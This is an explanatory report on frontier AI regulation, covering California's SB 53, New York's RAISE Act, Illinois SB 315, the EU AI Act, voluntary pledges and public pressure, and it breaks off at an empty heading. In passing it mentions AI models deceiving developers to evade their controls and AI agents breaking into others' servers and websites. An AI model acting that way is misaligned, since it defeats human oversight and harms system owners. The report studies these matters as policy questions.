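# Mandatory and incentive-based regulation of frontier AI developers: safety disclosure, compute and public pressure

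## The two kinds of regulation and the role of public pressure

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments can try to make these companies more careful in two broad ways. Mandatory regulation requires them to do things such as publish their safety tests or report how much computing power they used, and fines them if they don't. Incentive-based regulation leaves the choice to the company but rewards care with money, legal protection or easier access to a market. Voters, customers, employees and investors can also punish careless developers, whether or not the government acts. A government's choice between requirements and rewards may strengthen or weaken this public pressure.

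Lawmakers need a more precise criterion than "most capable", and in the United States they often use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations. A developer must count the first training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so it can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The heavier duties apply only to developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Compute is a rough proxy for danger, but a developer can count it before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

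Safety disclosure is the information a developer gives the public or a government about its models' risks, its safeguards and its incidents. Examples include a test result showing that a model can help someone build a weapon, and a report that a model broke into someone else's server.

### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders judging a developer would want to know what its models can do, how hard it looked for problems, what went wrong, and which models it is running internally. Companies publish rather little of this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave 13 AI companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that fall may reflect changes in the index, which revised many of its indicators and scored several companies for the first time. Some companies also stopped publishing information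 they had previously disclosed, which is clearer evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs, a smaller developer, reported its training compute in 2024 as 6 × 10^23 operations, well under one per cent of California's threshold, but gave no figure in 2025.

Training compute is among the topics companies disclose least about, which is awkward when a law uses it to decide whom it covers. IBM scored 95 on the same index, so it must be possible to publish most of these facts, though IBM sells mainly to businesses, and such companies generally scored higher. Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five landed in the middle. The index team guesses that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one, which suggests that public pressure increases disclosure only up to a point.

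Outsiders know least about what companies do with models they haven't released. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that when a product is on the market, users complain about it, researchers and rivals test it, and journalists write about it. A model that only the company's own staff use gets none of this scrutiny, yet it may be riskier than the released version. Companies often run "helpful-only" models in-house, which comply with any request, and can let them do things that customers' models can't, such as launch training runs or change the company's own code. Nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site, and drug companies must send their trial plans to the regulator before they start testing, but nobody routinely has comparable access to an AI developer. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose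 About Internal Deployments?*, propose that developers report on the capabilities of these internal models, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge of them.

Even if developers handed over the files, much of the expertise needed to read them would remain inside the companies, as *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) acknowledges. But without the files, the public has nothing to react to. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) likewise argues that if outside reviewers working within a developer publish nothing, the developer can ignore a serious finding without public consequences.

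### Rules, rewards and pledges

A useful way to sort the instruments is to ask what happens to a firm that says no.

A mandatory rule applies to a firm whether or not the firm agrees to it, and a firm that doesn't comply breaks the law and can be penalized. Under California's SB 53, for example, a large frontier developer must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty if it doesn't.

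Under an incentive-based instrument, a firm that declines loses money or some other advantage but breaks no law. Subsidies and tax credits work this way, as do taxes, since a firm may carry on as before and pay. Safe harbours, which protect firms that meet a stated standard from some legal liability, also belong here. Clear AI examples are hard to find, but the nearest is CalCompute, a public computing cluster for which the same California statute requires a plan. Computing power is expensive, so a share of a public cluster amounts to a subsidy in kind, and a state that offered it in return for safety disclosure would be using an incentive-based instrument. For now, the statute provides only for a group to design the cluster, and only if the legislature appropriates the money.

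A voluntary programme is a set of pledges that firms may choose to make, with or without a reward from government. A firm that stays out may lose only some goodwill. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) describes the White House Accord as a voluntary agreement of this kind, to "self-police". President Trump signed it in September 2026 with leading figures from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and xAI.

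Real schemes mix the two kinds of regulation. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a safety plan but lets the developer write it. The developer can also choose whether to use outside evaluators, but must report how far they took part. In the European Union, the AI Act is binding, but companies can choose whether to sign the accompanying Code of Practice, which gives signatories a list of measures that count as complying with the Act. Pledges can also become requirements. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that about two months after the Accord, the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

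Lawmakers also borrow from industry practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine frameworks, found that the strictest state bills failed, and that those that became law were modest and resembled what the industry was already doing. So some of the conduct that seems to result from a mandatory rule may be conduct that companies had already chosen, perhaps because they expected a law.

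### Where public pressure comes from

Public pressure means the penalties that people outside government, including a firm's own staff, impose or threaten to impose on the firm for its conduct. These penalties differ a lot depending on the form the pressure takes.

Voters can subject developers to regulation by electing people who will pass a law. They can also limit developers' compute by opposing data centres, the buildings full of chips where companies train and run their models. In November 2026 American voters decided 41 local ballot contests touching on data centres, and the side opposing development won 40 of them, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. These results were not a national verdict on AI safety. Of the measures that passed, 21 were in Ohio, and they ranged from outright bans to zoning and approval requirements, according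 to Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*. People's worries included electricity bills and water, and one Republican pollster found that AI drove just 1% of votes.

Still, many people want tighter control of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 American adults polled in September 2026 thought AI was developing too quickly. Nearly seven in ten likely voters in Georgia told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that they wanted the government to do more to regulate AI rather than leave companies to regulate themselves. But they apparently don't choose candidates on that basis, which gives politicians less reason to act.

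Customers can put pressure on a developer by taking their money elsewhere. In early 2026 a campaign named QuitGPT urged people to drop ChatGPT after OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon. KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) gives the campaign's own count of 2.5 million supporters, which includes people who only shared the news online. Even if all of them had left, ChatGPT would have lost less than a third of one per cent of its 900 million weekly users. Anthropic's rival app rose to the top of Apple's App Store at the same time, so the boycott may have hurt OpenAI more than that percentage suggests. By June, though, ChatGPT had passed a billion monthly app users, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). These totals don't show whether it would have grown faster without the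 boycott.

Employees can resign, refuse a project or tell outsiders what they know. Resignations and refusals deprive the firm of scarce skills, while disclosures undermine its secrecy, which is the main protection its internal models have from scrutiny. Several of the new AI laws protect whistleblowers for this reason.

Investors can sell their shares or demand a higher return for the risk they carry. They rely on company filings, where false statements can bring legal liability. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) reports that the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. It also cites evidence that injuries in American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. However, this duty to disclose applies to companies with publicly traded shares, and some leading AI developers have grown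 very large while privately held.

Media coverage damages a firm's reputation, but it does harm mostly by triggering the other channels. Exposure can also change a firm's behavior fairly directly. *Whose Risks Count?* notes that providers narrowed the gaps in several AI systems' error rates after an independent audit published them. Courts can cost a firm money. Wan and colleagues mention in passing that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*. That was a copyright case, so it shows how large a legal bill can get but is little guide to how a court would treat a safety failure.

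### Two questions and one equation

When a government introduces a disclosure law, public pressure might change in two separate ways, which people who argue about regulation tend to confuse.

The law might change the pressure effect, which is how strongly a firm responds to a given amount of pressure. A law that forces a developer to publish its safety plan gives journalists a promise to check, so the same newspaper story might hurt the developer more. Or it might hurt less, because the developer can simply reply that it obeys the law.

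The law might also change the amount of public pressure. Voters who hear that the government has dealt with AI may turn to other issues. Published incident reports might instead frighten them and increase the pressure. Voluntary pledges could also affect it, since a public that sees companies behaving well may stop asking for a law, which economists call crowding out.

An equation keeps the pressure effect separate from everything else:

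conduct = a + b(pressure) + c(rule) + d(pressure × rule)

Suppose conduct is a disclosure score from 0 to 100, pressure runs from 0 to 10, and rule is 1 if the law exists and 0 if it doesn't. Then a is the score with neither pressure nor law, b is what each point of pressure adds when there is no law, and c is what the law adds when there is no pressure. The term d is how much the law changes the effect of each point of pressure, so with the law in force each point adds b + d.

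This example uses invented numbers, with a = 20, b = 4 and c = 20. Without a law, pressure of 5 gives a score of 20 + (4 × 5) = 40. With the law and d = +2, the same pressure gives 20 + 20 + 20 + (2 × 5) = 70. The table compares this with d = −2 and shows the scores if pressure rises to 8.

| | Score at pressure 5 | Score at pressure 8 | Gain from the extra pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 40 | 52 | 12 |
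| Law, d = +2 | 70 | 88 | 18 |
| Law, d = −2 | 50 | 56 | 6 |

When d is positive, law and pressure reinforce each other, so three more points of pressure improve conduct by 18 points with the law, compared with 12 without it. When d is negative, one substitutes for the other, and the same increase in pressure adds only 6 points because the law already secures much of what campaigners would have won. The firm still behaves better with the law than without it in both columns. But when d is negative, the law improves conduct most where public pressure is low (by 20 points at zero pressure and 4 points at pressure 8), so a government might do best to aim it at firms and activities that get little public attention.

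The equation takes the level of pressure as given, so the law's effect on that level has to be considered separately. If d stays at +2 but the law reassures people so much that pressure drops from 5 to 2, the score is 20 + 8 + 20 + 4 = 52. The law has then raised the score by 12 points, compared with 30 if pressure had stayed at 5. If the law's disclosures instead alarm people and push pressure up to 8, the score is 88. An instrument can therefore make pressure more effective and still lose most of the benefit by reducing the amount of pressure.

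The same arithmetic works for a subsidy or a pledge scheme, though c and d are likely to have different values. There is some reason to expect a positive d for rules that make hidden conduct public, because people can hardly put pressure on developers over conduct they can't see. A rule under which developers report confidentially to a government office lacks this advantage, though it may achieve other things.

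No study found so far estimates d for AI developers. The closest work examines disclosure itself. *Whose Risks Count?* checks whether companies had warned of a type of risk before an incident of that type occurred. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) reviews the annual filings of more than 7,000 American public companies to see which AI risks they mention. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores developers on earlier pledges using what they have published, and notes that a company might have kept a promise without publishing proof. These studies don't measure how a developer's response to pressure changes once a rule arrives. That is hard to measure from AI data because legislatures tend to act when the public is already alarmed, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the pressure.

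Older industries provide more evidence. Penn State's *Public pressure influences whether companies reduce their environmental impact* describes the 33/50 programme, a voluntary American scheme for cutting toxic emissions. Among the companies that joined, only the major polluters cut their emissions relative to non-participants, which the researchers attribute to the closer public scrutiny they faced. Smaller polluters benefited from the programme's good reputation, but some polluted more after joining.

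## Laws that require safety disclosure

Four laws require frontier developers to disclose safety information. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, takes effect the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

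The three state laws are so similar that *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes them as a de facto national standard for incident reporting. SB 53 came first and the other two borrow heavily from it, so this section goes through SB 53 from start to finish and notes where the others differ.

### Who has to comply

SB 53 has two tiers of requirements, according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers a company as soon as it begins training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. The company must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. If its revenue is above $500 million, it must also publish a safety plan, known as a frontier AI framework, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses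 internally.

New York uses the same two figures. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the state's law covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate even partly in New York, so a developer can't avoid it by having its headquarters elsewhere. Illinois closely follows the other two states' definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

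The European threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and has no revenue test. A company whose model exceeds it can request a waiver from the European AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models. CSIS notes that the EU can also designate smaller models to bring them under the same rules if it considers them dangerous enough.

The state laws deal only with catastrophes, which California and New York define as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have contributed in one of a few ways, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. The EU's list of risks is longer and includes large-scale manipulation of the public.

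Because many developers don't publish their training compute, outsiders may not know which ones the laws cover. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review its law's definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether anyone besides the developer can verify who falls under them. New York will publish a list of the large developers that have registered, so outsiders will at least be able to notice if one is missing.

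### What developers must publish

A large developer's framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it responds, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it manages risks from models its own staff use. SB 53 requires the company to describe how it "approaches" these topics, while New York's version requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them (bill text, New York State Senate, 2026).

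SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which is probably the law's most important feature. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, point out that the commitments in a framework are legally binding and that a company can be fined for breaking them. A company may still change its framework, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

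The other public document is the transparency report, which developers publish with each new model. A smaller developer's report must give a website, a way to get in touch, the release date, the languages and the intended uses, little of which helps anyone judge safety. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. Companies can put all of this in the "system cards" that many already publish with new models.

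Developers can redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This ban could presumably cover a blog post or an interview, since it isn't limited to the required documents.

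Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model before release, then releases a model whose transparency report shows that no outside evaluators took part. A journalist can spot the contradiction by comparing two web pages, and the company can't dismiss the promise as an informal aspiration, because it was binding. Before SB 53, the company could have quietly edited the framework the week before the release. This difference is a reason to expect a positive d in the previous section's equation, meaning that the law makes a given amount of public pressure more effective.

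European law gives the public less information. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. But developers send the evidence of their compliance mainly to the AI Office.

### What only the government sees

Three kinds of information go to the state of California but not to its residents:

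- reports of critical safety incidents
- summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from a large developer's internal use of its models
- reports from whistleblowers

All three are exempt from the state's public records law. The legislature's reason was that releasing the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That's a fair concern while a report describes an unrepaired security hole. But the exemption has no expiry date, so it still applies after the company has fixed the hole, when the concern is less convincing.

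The California Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and gives the public an annual summary, which must be anonymized and aggregated. Californians might learn, for example, that developers reported nine incidents, but not which developers reported them. That number could alarm people and increase public demand for regulation, but customers wouldn't know which companies to leave. California's summaries begin in January 2027, and New York's begin a year later.

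The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrower than the term suggests. The theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the same is true of losing control of a model. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can count without any injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The bill's final amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm," according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. So an AI agent that broke into another company's server and caused only modest damage might never appear in California's figures, even though regulators would learn the most about what could come next from near misses like this.

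SB 53 protects employees who work on safety risks if they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone senior inside the company. It also bans contracts that would stop them from doing so. The law adds no new protection for employees who take their concerns to journalists or the public.

### Deadlines and checks

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours from when they either determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second trigger stops a company from delaying its report by prolonging its internal inquiry. Illinois also allows 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). In all three states, the limit falls to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

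| Law | Training compute | Revenue test for the fuller duties | Deadline for most incidents | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million | 15 days | Optional |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million | 72 hours | Optional |
| Illinois SB 315 | Close to California's | Close to California's | 72 hours | Every year from 2028 |
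| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 operations | None | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Not required by the Act itself |

The voluntary Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines according to the type of harm. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Theft of a model's weights counts as such a breach even if no one is hurt.

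The laws differ most in who checks the developer's work. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives from developers, but no office has to assess the quality of their frameworks. New York has set up a dedicated office inside its financial regulator, called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). A new research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

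Illinois went further than New York and California. Its SB 315 is the first American law to require large developers to undergo an independent compliance audit every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. CSIS reports that New York's first draft required an outside audit, which legislators removed after fierce opposition, and that California's legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before passing the bill. Both states may still get some of the benefit, since the same companies will have to undergo audits in Illinois.

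In Europe the AI Office can require a developer to hand over documents and to give it access to a model for testing. Kodama and Chen quote Commission guidelines under which developers that haven't signed the Code of Practice, such as Meta, may receive more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

### What a fine is worth

California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. New York's limits are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the governor's signing statement in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. Private citizens can't sue a developer under the state's RAISE Act, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) shows. Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose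 models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with an annual turnover of $10 billion, a $1 million fine is 0.01% of turnover, or a little under an hour of sales. A fine of 3% of turnover is $300 million, or about eleven days of sales.

To see what this means for public pressure, imagine that the company could gain $20 million by skipping tests it had promised and releasing a model early. Suppose it has a 50% chance of getting caught. If it only cares about money, it will keep its promise when

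chance of getting caught × (fine + reputational loss) ≥ gain from breaking the rule

With these invented numbers, the fine and the reputational loss must add up to at least $40 million. The table shows how much of that must be reputational loss if the authorities impose the maximum fine for one violation.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of turnover | Reputational loss needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, any violation | $1 million | 0.01% | $39 million |
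| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.03% | $37 million |
| European Union | $300 million | 3% | None |

Under California's law, almost 98% of the deterrent in this example has to come from customers, investors, employees and others who would punish the company for breaking its word. If the chance of getting caught were only 10%, the total loss would have to reach $200 million, including $199 million in reputational loss. The maximum European fine would still be enough by itself.

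A loss of $39 million is about 0.4% of the company's annual sales. Even if every supporter of the QuitGPT boycott had left ChatGPT, the app would have lost less than 0.4% of its users. The comparison is loose because users aren't the same as revenue, but it suggests that California is relying on a kind of pressure that campaigners haven't found easy to produce.

The calculation probably understates the force of SB 53. The cap applies to each violation, and a company that ignored its framework for months might have committed dozens. The attorney general's lawsuits are also public, and one accusing a developer of lying about catastrophic risk might hurt it far more through lost contracts and recruits than through the fine. The small penalty could therefore work mainly by giving the attorney general a reason to publish the facts. The European figure of $300 million is a maximum, and the Commission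 may well impose a smaller fine.

Reputation is also a poor substitute for fines when the duty is confidential. If a company fails to report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, customers won't know about the incident, let alone the missing report. The fine is small, and there's no public reaction to add to it, at least until somebody sues or leaks the information. California would gain more by raising fines for these confidential duties than for the public ones.

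### What has happened so far

Much of the public disclosure that SB 53 requires was already industry practice. The legislature found that the major developers had been publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported enough or consistently. For those companies, the law mostly made a voluntary practice mandatory. The requirement still matters, because several developers disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024. But since the major developers were already publishing such documents, it is hard to attribute any particular one from 2026 to SB 53.

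The confidential disclosures are even harder to judge. Almost a year after SB 53 took effect, the public has no official count of the incidents that developers have reported, and the first annual summary isn't due until January 2027. A very low count could mean that little went wrong, that the law's definition of an incident excludes most of what went wrong, or that companies aren't reporting, and an aggregated summary may not show which explanation is correct.

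Experience in Europe hints that underreporting is a real problem. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses two incidents in 2026 involving OpenAI. One concerned RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language, and the other was a breach of an Australian government health portal. OpenAI didn't report the RubyGems incident and hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about the Australian one. The institute thinks this may be partly because the scope of the reporting duty is unclear. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death or serious harm to property, so a company can argue that an intrusion without such consequences doesn't count. This gap looks much like the one in California's definition.

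Most visible enforcement has come under older laws. Many states have sued AI companies over harmful chatbot conversations, and a few have sued or are considering suing after AI agents intruded into other people's websites. According to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026), state attorneys general have generally relied on consumer protection law in these cases.

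New York has prepared more openly than California, opening an online portal where large developers must register by 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a developer must renew its statement every two years, pay a share of the cost of running the office and, if it's privately held, name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. A developer that operates a frontier model in New York without filing faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. This is registration rather than licensing, because DIGIT doesn't have to decide that a developer's models are safe.

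DIGIT will need staff if it is to do more than collect forms. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced the office's first full-time hire only in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. In November, Attorney General Letitia James created a unit for AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET), which will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. The unit was still recruiting lawyers later that month.

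In September, James also invited workers at AI companies to send her confidential complaints about dangerous or illegal conduct, although the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, according to CSIS. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* advises companies to expect more such complaints and more investigations as a result. The invitation could raise the chance of getting caught, which in the calculation above matters at least as much as the size of the fine.

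Public pressure can affect enforcement too. In both California and New York, an elected attorney general decides whether to sue. Thirteen new attorneys general take office across the country in January 2027, and Legal 500 reports that some of them campaigned on issues such as AI safety. Even if AI doesn't decide how people vote for senator, their attorney general may want to build a reputation on AI cases.

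### Companies writing their own rules

The main objection to these laws is that a developer can comply with them and still be reckless, because it writes its own framework and the state holds it to what it wrote. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, complains that the state laws leave developers "grading their own homework." The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 that the bill didn't prescribe particular standards for companies' safety plans.

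Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. It adds that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years, with no external standard to prevent this. Meanwhile, the federal government has judged the adequacy of safety practices case by case. In June 2026 it restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back a release.

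The claim about adequacy fits American law better than European law. The AI Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risks as well as describe how they approach them, and the Commission can demand further safeguards or have a model withdrawn from the market. It may never use that power against a leading American company.

Making frameworks binding also gives companies a reason to write them vaguely, because a promise to "take appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a list of precise commitments. New York's requirement for detail counters this incentive. So does the duty to explain changes publicly, since people would notice if a company weakened a precise framework. But neither does much about a framework that was vague from the beginning.

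Defenders of SB 53 answer with the phrase "trust but verify", which comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned that report after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. Ziosi and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November 2026, set out the reasoning in more detail. AI changes so fast that a government which writes detailed standards now may lock in bad ones, but a government which waits for certainty may act too late. Developers have much of the relevant expertise. So the state lets them design their own safeguards, makes them disclose the evidence, checks their claims and uses what it learns to write better rules later. (One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at the California office that receives the incident reports.)

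This is a decent argument for beginning with disclosure, but a weaker defence of SB 53 in its current form, because California has trusted developers much more than it has verified what they disclose. Ziosi and colleagues largely concede this. They want the state to improve its capacity to evaluate models and to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. They also treat some basic questions as open, including how detailed frameworks should be, and don't think regulation should end with SB 53.

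The argument also depends on the government writing those better rules, and there are some signs that it might. Newsom recommended further AI laws in November 2026, and Hochul has said she is looking for ways to build on the RAISE Act. Illinois has already added audits to the model it borrowed. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a broader move from self-reported disclosure to independent verification.

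An audit of compliance answers only part of the objection, because an auditor in Illinois can find that a company kept all its promises when the promises themselves may have been too weak. The Washington Examiner piece proposes something closer to a car crash test. Independent experts would examine the models themselves, and a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would help decide how much risk is acceptable. The public would also understand a failed test much more easily than a breach of a company's framework. But such tests would be hard to design, because experts don't yet agree on what would count as passing for several of the risks in SB 53, such as a model evading its developer's control.

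## Voluntary pledges and rewards for safety disclosure

California and New York put so little money behind their disclosure laws that the laws depend heavily on companies' concern for their reputations. Governments can also reward developers for cooperating. American and European governments have so far offered or considered rewards ranging from a signing at the White House to near-total protection from negligence lawsuits.

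The table lists the main instruments, very roughly in order of what they are worth to the company.

| Instrument | Status | What the company gives | What it gets | Who checks | If it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Exists | Testing, security, public reports | Goodwill | Nobody | Bad publicity at most |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Exists | A published safety framework | Goodwill | No official body | Bad publicity at most |
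| White House Accord, 2026 | Exists | Internal controls, an auditor, board oversight | Goodwill | An auditor the company hires | Bad publicity at most |
| EU Code of Practice | Exists | A set list of safety measures | A simpler way to show it obeys the AI Act | European AI Office | It must show this some other way |
| California's SB 813 | Law, not yet operating | An optional audit | Evidence for use in court | A state-designated auditor | No fresh evidence |
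| Insurance discount | Private contract | Test results and incident records | Lower premiums | The insurer | Higher premiums or no cover |
| Procurement preference | Proposed | Proof of safe practices | A better chance of government contracts | The buyer or a certifier | No preference |
| Tax credit | Proposed | Spending on safety | A lower tax bill | Tax officials and auditors | No credit |
| Safe harbour | Proposed | Certification | Protection from some lawsuits | A private certifier | No protection from later claims |

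### Promises to governments

Seven AI companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They made eight promises, which included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights from theft and reporting publicly on what their models can do. They said they would keep these promises until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

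The wording of the White House pledges gave companies a lot of leeway. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any on the market at the time, including GPT-4, so a company whose models stayed at that level had promised very little. The September version applied to models more powerful than the company's own best one. The White House set up no system to monitor what the companies did afterward.

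At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies pledged to publish safety frameworks that define an intolerable level of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but it is much harder to check whether the company would abandon a model that had been very expensive to train.

Anthropic had made a similar promise in its safety policy, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but dropped it in February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The reasoning is understandable, since a company that pauses alone lets its rivals catch up. But it means the pledge was weakest under intense competition, when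 the public would most want a company to keep it.

Customers don't seem to have punished Anthropic much for the change. Its app still topped Apple's App Store during the QuitGPT boycott. Perhaps customers thought the change was reasonable, but I suspect most never heard about it.

The White House Accord of September 2026 is more concrete than the pledges of 2023. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of oversight: controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the team and the auditor. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies committed to hiring an auditor and forming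 the internal team by the end of December, and to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have the board committees meet by the January date.

Auditing is the weak point. Each company hires its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. None of the four layers requires anyone to tell the public what the auditor found, so a journalist might discover in January that a company has no auditor, but not that its auditor has serious concerns.

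Joining could carry some legal risk, because the signatories promise to meet regularly to set standards, and competitors who coordinate can face antitrust claims. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued over companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A statute would reduce this risk, because each company would be obeying the state instead of making an agreement with its rivals.

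### Whether companies kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* provides the most detailed evidence about what companies do after signing. It scores all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the wording of the eight 2023 commitments. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 answers, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

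The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. The researchers suspect that the commitments better matched how the July group already did business.

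Companies did best where they had other reasons to act. All 16 reported what their models could do, which doubles as advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. Just one company, Anthropic, mentioned a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. On the security of model weights, 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which can't be right if 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks on the three questions.)

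Those zeros may exaggerate the problem, because a company has good reasons not to describe its security in public, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Other scores are probably too generous. Companies scored very well on labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of them didn't make models that produce either. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

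A bigger limitation is that nobody scored the companies before they signed. OpenAI may have scored 83% because it changed its behavior to keep its word, or because it had promised to do what it was already doing. The study therefore can't show how much the pledges added, which is c in the first section's equation. Partly to make this easier to judge, the study recommends that companies report what they have done about a pledge six months after making it.

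### Making compliance easier

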